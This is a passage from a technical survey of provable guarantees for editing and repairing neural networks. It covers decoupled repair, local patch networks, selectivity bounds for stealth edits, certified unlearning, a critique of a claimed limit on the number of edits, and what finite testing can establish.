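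holds exactly for a weight change $\delta$ of any size. In an ordinary network, the corresponding system $J\delta=r$ is only an approximation. The conditions are now linear inequalities in $\delta$, and a linear program finds the smallest solution in polynomial time. "Smallest" here refers to the sum of the absolute changes or to the largest one.

In one of their examples, a network returns −0.5 for the input 0.5 and −1 for the input 1.5. The engineer wants the first output to be between −1 and −0.8 and the second between −0.2 and 0. Three of the first layer's parameters affect these outputs:

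$$N'(0.5)=-0.5-0.5\,\delta_1,\qquad N'(1.5)=-1-1.5\,\delta_1+1.5\,\delta_2+\delta_3 .$$

The smallest repair is $\delta_1=0.6$, $\delta_2\approx1.13$ and $\delta_3=0$, which gives outputs of −0.8 and −0.2, both exactly on the edge of the allowed range. Minimal repairs typically end up on the edge, so rounding the weights could break the guarantee unless the engineer asks for a margin.

If the linear program has no solution, no change to that layer of the decoupled network can meet the conditions. A failed fine-tuning run doesn't prove this, because the settings may have been poor. A repair of the ordinary network might still be possible, because it can also switch neurons on or off.

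Sotoudeh and Thakur tested the method on SqueezeNet, an image classifier with about 728,000 parameters that had classified 18.6% of 752 difficult photographs correctly. The method found repairs that made all 752 classifications correct in seven of ten layers, proved that no such repair existed in two, and ran out of time on one. The repair that least reduced accuracy on ordinary photographs took eight and a half minutes and lowered it by 5.3 percentage points, compared with 13.4 and 15.4 points for two fine-tuning runs. Selecting the layer by this same measure somewhat favors the repair in the comparison.

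The guarantee doesn't cover those ordinary photographs. Majd and colleagues point out that the smallest weight change isn't necessarily the least harmful, so their method also minimizes the original training loss on a sample of inputs.

### Whole regions of inputs

A ReLU network divides its input space into regions with flat sides and is linear within each region. In a decoupled network, changing the second copy's weights doesn't move these regions. If a linear function meets a set of linear conditions at a region's corners, it also meets them everywhere inside, so checking finitely many corners covers every input in the region.

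Sotoudeh and Thakur applied this to a digit classifier with 88,010 parameters, whose accuracy was 96.5% on clear images but only 19.5% on foggy ones. They required the correct answer at every point on 100 lines, each running from a clear image to a foggy version of it, which came to 16,024 corners. These are the results for repairing the last layer and for two fine-tuning runs with different learning rates:

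| Method | Guarantee on the lines | Gain on other foggy images | Loss on clear images | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decoupled repair | Yes | 46.0 points | 5.9 points | 18.4 s |
| Fine-tuning, higher rate | No | 37.7 points | 31.4 points | 3.1 s |
| Fine-tuning, lower rate | No | 60.0 points | 3.2 points | 1.6 s |

The better fine-tuning run beat the repair on both kinds of image. An edit proven to work on certain inputs can therefore still do worse than another edit on other inputs.

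Region repair also becomes harder as input dimensions increase. Sotoudeh and Thakur repaired an aircraft collision-avoidance network with 13,350 parameters and five inputs. The safety rule applied to a five-dimensional region, but at this size they could compute linear regions only in two dimensions, so they repaired ten flat slices. The repair took 21 seconds, and all 5,466 test points that had been correct stayed correct. Of 5,466 known violations outside the slices, 290 remained, so the repaired network still violates the full rule.

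A decoupled repair can change outputs far from the faulty region and can make the output jump at region boundaries. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (Fu and Li, 2021) instead leaves the network as it is and adds a small patch network. Suppose the faulty region $A$ consists of the inputs with $a_i\cdot x\le b_i$ for every $i$. The patch equals the required correction on $A$ and falls to zero once an input violates any of these inequalities by $1/\gamma$, where the engineer chooses $\gamma$. For example, with $\gamma=10$, a patch that adds 2 to the output on the interval from 0 to 1 falls to zero at −0.1 and 1.1.

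Fu and Li prove that for a large enough $\gamma$, outputs stay exactly the same on every linear region that doesn't touch $A$. Outputs on a region that touches $A$ may change, but if they met the specification before, they still do. The patch also has the smallest maximum change of any repair that is linear on $A$. Fu and Li leave the required size of $\gamma$ to future work.

A large $\gamma$ makes the network steep near the patch. In the example, the slope at the edges is 20, and with $\gamma=100$ it would be 200. Any continuous repair has this problem, because if an output changes by $r$ at one point and not at all at a distance $D$, the change must have a slope of at least $\|r\|/D$ somewhere between them. Very precise locality therefore makes the repaired network sensitive to small input changes near the edge.

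Fu and Li compared patches with decoupled repair on a simpler collision-avoidance network with about 3,000 parameters. After they repaired 50 faulty regions, the patches broke none of the 79 correct regions they checked, and accuracy was 98.1%. Decoupled repair of the first hidden layer broke 8% of those regions, and accuracy was 83.8%. Each patch added 66 parameters on average.

The patches generalized very little. Fu and Li repaired 10, 20, 50 and 100 misclassified images from a digit test set of 10,000, and test accuracy rose from 98.0% to 98.1%, 98.2%, 98.5% and 99.0%, respectively. The repaired images alone account for these gains.

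Their largest network was a version of the image classifier AlexNet with around 60 million parameters. They patched it in one of its last layers, because a region in pixel space would have had too many sides. Accuracy fell from 83.1% to 81.3% after 50 repairs, and to 68.9% after decoupled repair. Here the locality guarantee applies only to the layer's internal features, so a patch can also affect a very different picture with similar features. Each patch added about 500,000 parameters.

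Llama 3 8B is more than 100 times larger than this network. Transformers also aren't piecewise linear, so checking corners isn't enough for them, although repairing listed points doesn't require piecewise linearity. *WARP* (2026) addresses guaranteed repair of inner layers in transformers for language tasks. Another obstacle is describing all the inputs a guarantee should cover. An engineer can describe every amount of fog between two images as a line, but nobody has a similar description of every way to ask about Grete Stern's husband.

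### Random prompts

For a language model, it may be more useful to bound how often an edit affects the wrong prompt. Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Stealth edits to large language models*, do this for edits that use a detector neuron. Let $\varphi(p)$ be the model's internal vector at the last token of prompt $p$, scaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be this vector for the prompt that needs correcting. In the simplest version, the neuron fires only if

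$$\varphi(p)\cdot\tau\ \ge\ 1-\theta .$$

With the paper's value of $\theta=0.005$, the two vectors must be within about 6 degrees of each other. When the neuron fires, it adds a vector optimized by gradient descent to produce the right answer.

The bound depends on the intrinsic dimension $n$, which measures how spread out the vectors of different prompts are. Let $q$ be the probability that two random prompts have vectors $x$ and $y$ with $x\cdot y\ge 1-4\theta+2\theta^2$. Then

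$$n=-1-\log_2 q,\qquad \Pr(\text{a random prompt triggers the edit})\ \le\ 2^{-(1+n)/2}=\sqrt q .$$

To see why, let $P$ be the probability that a random prompt triggers the edit. Two independent prompts both trigger it with probability $P^2$. When they do, both vectors are within a certain angle of $\tau$ and therefore within twice that angle of each other, which is the condition that defines $q$. Therefore $P^2\le q$.

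If $n=40$, the bound is $2^{-20.5}$, or about 7 in 10 million. With 4,000 such edits in one model, the probability that a random prompt triggers at least one of them could be up to 4,000 times that bound, or about 0.27%.

The theorem holds for any trigger, but only for prompts from the distribution used to measure $n$. Sutton and colleagues estimated $n$ from 20,000 Wikipedia prompts, which real users' questions may not resemble. The sample size also limits how large an $n$ they can measure. These prompts form about 200 million pairs, so the smallest nonzero value of $q$ they could observe is 1 in 200 million, which corresponds to $n\approx26.6$ and a bound of about 7 in 100,000. If $n$ were 40, finding a single close pair would take about two million prompts on average.

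Researchers corrected the responses of Llama 3 8B, GPT-J and Mamba to 1,000 prompts from each of two datasets, one prompt at a time. When the edit was made in the middle or later layers, almost no other prompt in the dataset triggered its detector. Each edit overwrites an existing neuron, and in later layers the loss of that neuron caused most of the small change in the model's other outputs.

Sutton and colleagues also put 1,000 or 4,000 corrections into one additional block, which leaves the existing weights unchanged and does nothing unless a detector fires. False triggers were extremely rare, except that edits in Mamba's early layers often triggered one another. These results include only corrections for which the search had found a working output vector.

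This selectivity limits the edit's generality, because a rewording triggers the edit only if its vector is also within 6 degrees of $\tau$. The theorem applies to rewordings too, if we treat them as the random prompts. For 90% of them to trigger the edit, their intrinsic dimension must be at most about −0.7. The minimum is −1, where all the vectors are practically the same. An edit could be both selective and general if rewordings formed a tight cluster away from all other prompts. Otherwise, raising $\theta$ makes more rewordings trigger the edit, but also more unrelated prompts.

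Sutton and colleagues accept this and aim to change the answer to just one prompt. They show that GRACE works in a similar way, which is consistent with its very low generality in the comparison with retrieval.

### Removed data

Certified unlearning is a guarantee about the weights. Let $U$ be the weights after unlearning and $A$ the weights from training on the retain set alone. Both are random, because the algorithms add noise. According to the definition that Mu and Klabjan (2024), in *Rewind-to-Delete*, use, unlearning is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-certified if, for every set $S$ of possible weights,

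$$\Pr[U\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A\in S]+\delta,\qquad \Pr[A\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[U\in S]+\delta .$$

With $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, anything that happens with probability 1% in the retrained model happens with probability at most about 2.7% in the unlearned one.

The certified unlearning guarantee covers every input, since a network's outputs depend only on its weights and the input. It also holds after rounding and further training, provided the retrained model used for comparison goes through the same steps. The certified model therefore can't produce the forgotten text much more often than that retrained model does. But the guarantee limits only the influence of the deleted data, so the certified model may still state a fact from that data if another document in the retain set contains it.

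For a convex loss, the derivation has two steps. Suppose the retain loss $L_R$ has a curvature of at least $\mu>0$ in every direction. It then has a single minimum $\theta_r$, and for any weights $\theta$,

$$\|\theta-\theta_r\|\ \le\ \frac{\|\nabla L_R(\theta)\|}{\mu}.$$

The developer can compute the right-hand side, and so can bound the distance to the retrained model without training it. In the earlier example of a model that stores the average of ten numbers, an influence function gave 4.6 instead of the correct 4.56. At 4.6, the retain loss has gradient 0.8 and curvature 18, so the bound is 0.8/18 ≈ 0.044, which is also the actual error.

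The second step hides this distance with noise. If the bound is $B$ and $\varepsilon\le1$, it is enough to add Gaussian noise to every weight with standard deviation

$$\sigma=\frac{B\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}.$$

For $B=0.044$, $\varepsilon=1$ and $\delta=0.00001$, $\sigma$ is about 0.22, or five times $B$, the distance the noise hides. The same $\sigma$ applies to every weight, so in a model with a million weights the noise vector would be about 4,800 times as long as $B$.

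The factor $1/\mu$ is the amplification factor of an inverse problem, because $\mu$ is a lower bound on the Hessian's smallest singular value. *Gaussian Certified Unlearning in High Dimensions* (2025) assumes a convex loss and a strongly convex regularizer, such as a Tikhonov penalty, to ensure a unique minimum. According to the paper, the main remaining challenge is checking whether its assumptions hold for transformers.

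Deep networks have nonconvex losses, with many minima and directions in which the curvature is zero or negative, so the bound no longer works. Mu and Klabjan bound the distance by following the training path instead. Their method goes back to a checkpoint $K$ steps before the end of training, repeats those $K$ steps without the deleted data, and adds noise. If training took $T$ steps of size $\eta$ on $n$ examples, of which $m$ have to go, the noise is

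$$\sigma=\frac{2mG\,h(K)\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{Ln\,\varepsilon},\qquad h(K)=\left[\left(1+\tfrac{\eta Ln}{n-m}\right)^{T-K}-1\right](1+\eta L)^K .$$

Here $G$ is an upper limit on the size of each example's gradient, and $L$ is a limit on how fast that gradient can change. The theorem also requires gradient descent on the full dataset with small enough steps.

The powers in $h(K)$ can make the required noise enormous. With 1,000 steps, $\eta L=0.01$, 1% of the data deleted, and $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ as before, repeating half of the training requires $\sigma\approx2{,}100\,G/L$, and repeating 90% still requires about $1{,}300\,G/L$. All 1,000 steps can move the weights by at most $10\,G/L$, so noise at this level would destroy the model. If the steps are a tenth as large, repeating half of the training requires only about $0.1\,G/L$.

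Mu and Klabjan tested the method on hospital records and on photographs of 100 celebrities. They estimated $L$ and $G$ from samples and trained on large batches instead of the full dataset, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply. Their main comparison also used a fixed $\sigma$ of 0.01. On the photographs, a network classified gender. The score below is the probability that it correctly ranks a random pair of examples, one from each class.

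| Model | Deleted people | Test photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.999 | 0.984 |
| Repeats 74% of training, with noise | 0.900 | 0.953 |
| Retrained, without noise | 0.946 | 0.984 |

The unlearned model does worse than the retrained one on the people whose data was deleted, which isn't an improvement if the goal is to match retraining. Unlearning also takes 74% as many steps as the original training.

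*Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (2025) notes that earlier nonconvex methods need $L$ to set the noise, which effectively rules out modern networks. Its own method doesn't assume smoothness. In *SoK*, Ren and colleagues describe such methods as combining noisy fine-tuning with specially adapted gradient steps. Clipping, which limits the length of a vector, can replace the smoothness assumption because it bounds the distance between any two clipped vectors for any loss. The developer then has to repair the damage from the clipping and the noise with further training.

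### A proposed limit on the number of edits

Some theorems concern what edits can't do. Guo (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, argues that an edit can't be perfectly local and perfectly general if a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. Suppose the layer stores $n$ features with keys of length 1 and $d$ entries, and let $\alpha=n/d>1$. The main assumption is that the keys are nearly orthogonal, with no inner product larger than $c/\sqrt d$. According to the theorem, an edit that changes one feature's value by exactly $r$ disturbs the other features by an average of at least

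$$\frac{c}{\sqrt d}\left(1-\frac1\alpha\right)\|r\| .$$

The qualitative part is correct if the other keys span the whole space, for the same reason that an edit can't preserve every output on a large enough keep set.

The size of the bound can't be right as stated. The assumption sets only an upper limit on the inner products, so keys that satisfy it for one value of $c$ also satisfy it for any larger value, which would make the guaranteed damage arbitrarily large. For keys spread evenly in all directions, ROME's formula for the minimum disturbance gives a correct lower bound of about $\|r\|\sqrt{(1-1/\alpha)/d}$ on the root-mean-square disturbance. With Guo's values for Llama-2 7B, $d=4{,}096$ and $\alpha=2.1$, this is 1.1% of the edit's size.

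Guo goes on to derive the number of edits a model can take before the total disturbance exceeds a tolerance $t$:

$$K^*=\frac{t\sqrt d}{c\,\eta_e\,(1-1/\alpha)} .$$

With an average edit size of $\eta_e=0.87$, $c=1.10$ and $t=0.1$, this gives a limit of about 13 edits for Llama-2 7B. But the formula adds the disturbances as if they all pointed the same way. Under the proof's assumption that the edits are independent, the disturbances partly cancel, and their total grows with $\sqrt{K}$. With the variance from Guo's proof, the limit would be about 85 edits and would grow in proportion to $d$ instead of $\sqrt d$.

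The assumption of near-orthogonality also looks doubtful. For Llama-2 7B, it limits the inner products to 0.017. If they are random with a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt d$, as the proof assumes, about 27% of pairs would exceed that limit. *Beyond the Covariance Trap* reports an average similarity of 0.04 between keys for different subjects, which is more than twice the limit, and two facts about one person can share a key. Sutton and colleagues found that the intrinsic dimension of a model's features is typically much lower than the layer's width, which suggests that the features are far from evenly spread.

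Guo's measurements partly support the formula. The table gives the share of 5,000 trivia facts that Llama-2 7B retained after a number of edits:

| Edits | ROME | MEMIT |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 96.2% | 97.8% |
| 10 | 90.8% | 94.7% |
| 15 | 84.1% | 90.4% |
| 25 | 74.3% | 83.7% |
| 50 | 58.1% | 72.9% |

With ROME, retention fell below 90% between 10 and 15 edits, as predicted. However, Guo set the tolerance to match the point where retention of these facts measurably declines, and tolerances from 0.05 to 0.15 would give predictions between 6 and 19 edits. For MEMIT, which edited three layers, the formula predicts 38 edits, but retention was only just above 90% at 15 edits and had fallen below it by 25.

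The measured limit also rose from 5 edits in GPT-2 Small to 13 in Llama-2 7B. This fits growth with $\sqrt d$ better than growth with $d$, so ROME's disturbances may add up instead of canceling, though the proof gives no reason why they would.

Other editors have handled many more edits. *KLOD* reports 99.89% success and 86.47% locality after 3,000 successive zsRE edits to Llama 3 8B, though it also found that better locality reduced generality, especially on CounterFact. Batch-equivalent MEMIT made 10,000 edits to Qwen3-8B without collapsing. These results don't strictly refute Guo, because the locality tests differ and Guo allows for more edits when each one changes more directions or layers. But they suggest that the limit of 13 edits is specific to ROME under one particular test, rather than a limit for language models.

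A vaguer claim about capacity is easier to defend. *MetaKE* (Liu et al.) proves that its approximate gradient improves the true objective only while the editing constraints leave a useful direction free. It notes that a long series of edits may use up such directions, and suggests monitoring how much freedom is left. Bounds on the weight norm don't measure this, since a small weight change can still alter an important output.

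### What a finite test can establish

Passing a finite set of tests can't, on its own, distinguish a good edit from one with a hidden failure. A patch like Fu and Li's could change the edited network's output in a small region that contains none of the test inputs, and the network would still pass every test. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a language model has about $10^{45}$ possible ten-token prompts, too many to test exhaustively.

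A test can easily miss a failure. Before the repair, Sotoudeh and Thakur's collision-avoidance network broke the safety rule on all ten slices, yet it was wrong on only three of the more than 150,000 random points they sampled from those slices for fine-tuning. A test of 10,000 such points would have found no failure about four times out of five.

Any guarantee about untested inputs requires an assumption about the network or about how the inputs arise. One such assumption is that the network is piecewise linear, which makes checking the corners sufficient. Another is a limit on how fast the output can change. If the output changes by at most $s$ per unit of distance and a tested output is at least $M$ away from being wrong, every input within $M/s$ of the tested one is safe. But covering all inputs this way quickly becomes impossible as the number of input variables grows. Dividing each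 variable's range into ten parts gives 100,000 cells for the collision-avoidance network, which has five variables, and $10^{784}$ for a 784-pixel digit image.

Random sampling requires no assumption about the network. If an edited model passes $N$ independent random tests, its failure rate is below about $3/N$ with 95% confidence. Passing 10,000 tests gives a limit of 0.03%, and a limit of 7 in 10 million would take more than four million tests. The limit holds only if future prompts come from the same distribution as the tests and the engineer didn't use the tests to choose the edit. It gives no assurance about the failure rate on a rare kind of prompt, or for a user who searches for failures.

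| Guarantee | What it covers | Main assumptions | Cost | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact closed-form edit | One layer's output for one key | The prompt produces that key | One linear solve, after the search for $v$ | The text, rewordings and all other prompts |
| Sotoudeh and Thakur's repair of listed inputs | The network's output on each input | Decoupled architecture; a solution exists in the chosen layer | A linear program and a second copy of the network | All unlisted inputs |
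| The same repair for regions | Every input in the regions | Piecewise linearity | Grows with the number of corners; two dimensions at most in their tests | Inputs outside the regions |
| Fu and Li's patches | The faulty region, and unchanged outputs on regions that don't touch it | Piecewise linearity; large enough $\gamma$ | Extra parameters for each region; steep edges | Similar errors elsewhere |
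| Sutton and colleagues' selectivity bound | The probability that a random prompt triggers the edit | Prompts from the distribution used to measure $n$ | One neuron per edit; little generality | Rewordings, and prompts from other distributions |
| Certified unlearning, convex loss | All outputs, compared with retraining | Curvature of at least $\mu$ in every direction | Noise on every weight | Facts that the retain set also contains |
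| Mu and Klabjan's certified unlearning, nonconvex loss | All outputs, compared with retraining | Known limits $G$ and $L$; full-batch training | Repeated training, and noise that can grow exponentially | Whether usable noise levels are possible for large models |
| $N$ random tests without a failure | The average failure rate | Future prompts resemble the tests | About $3/p$ tests for a failure rate below $p$ | Rare or deliberately chosen prompts |
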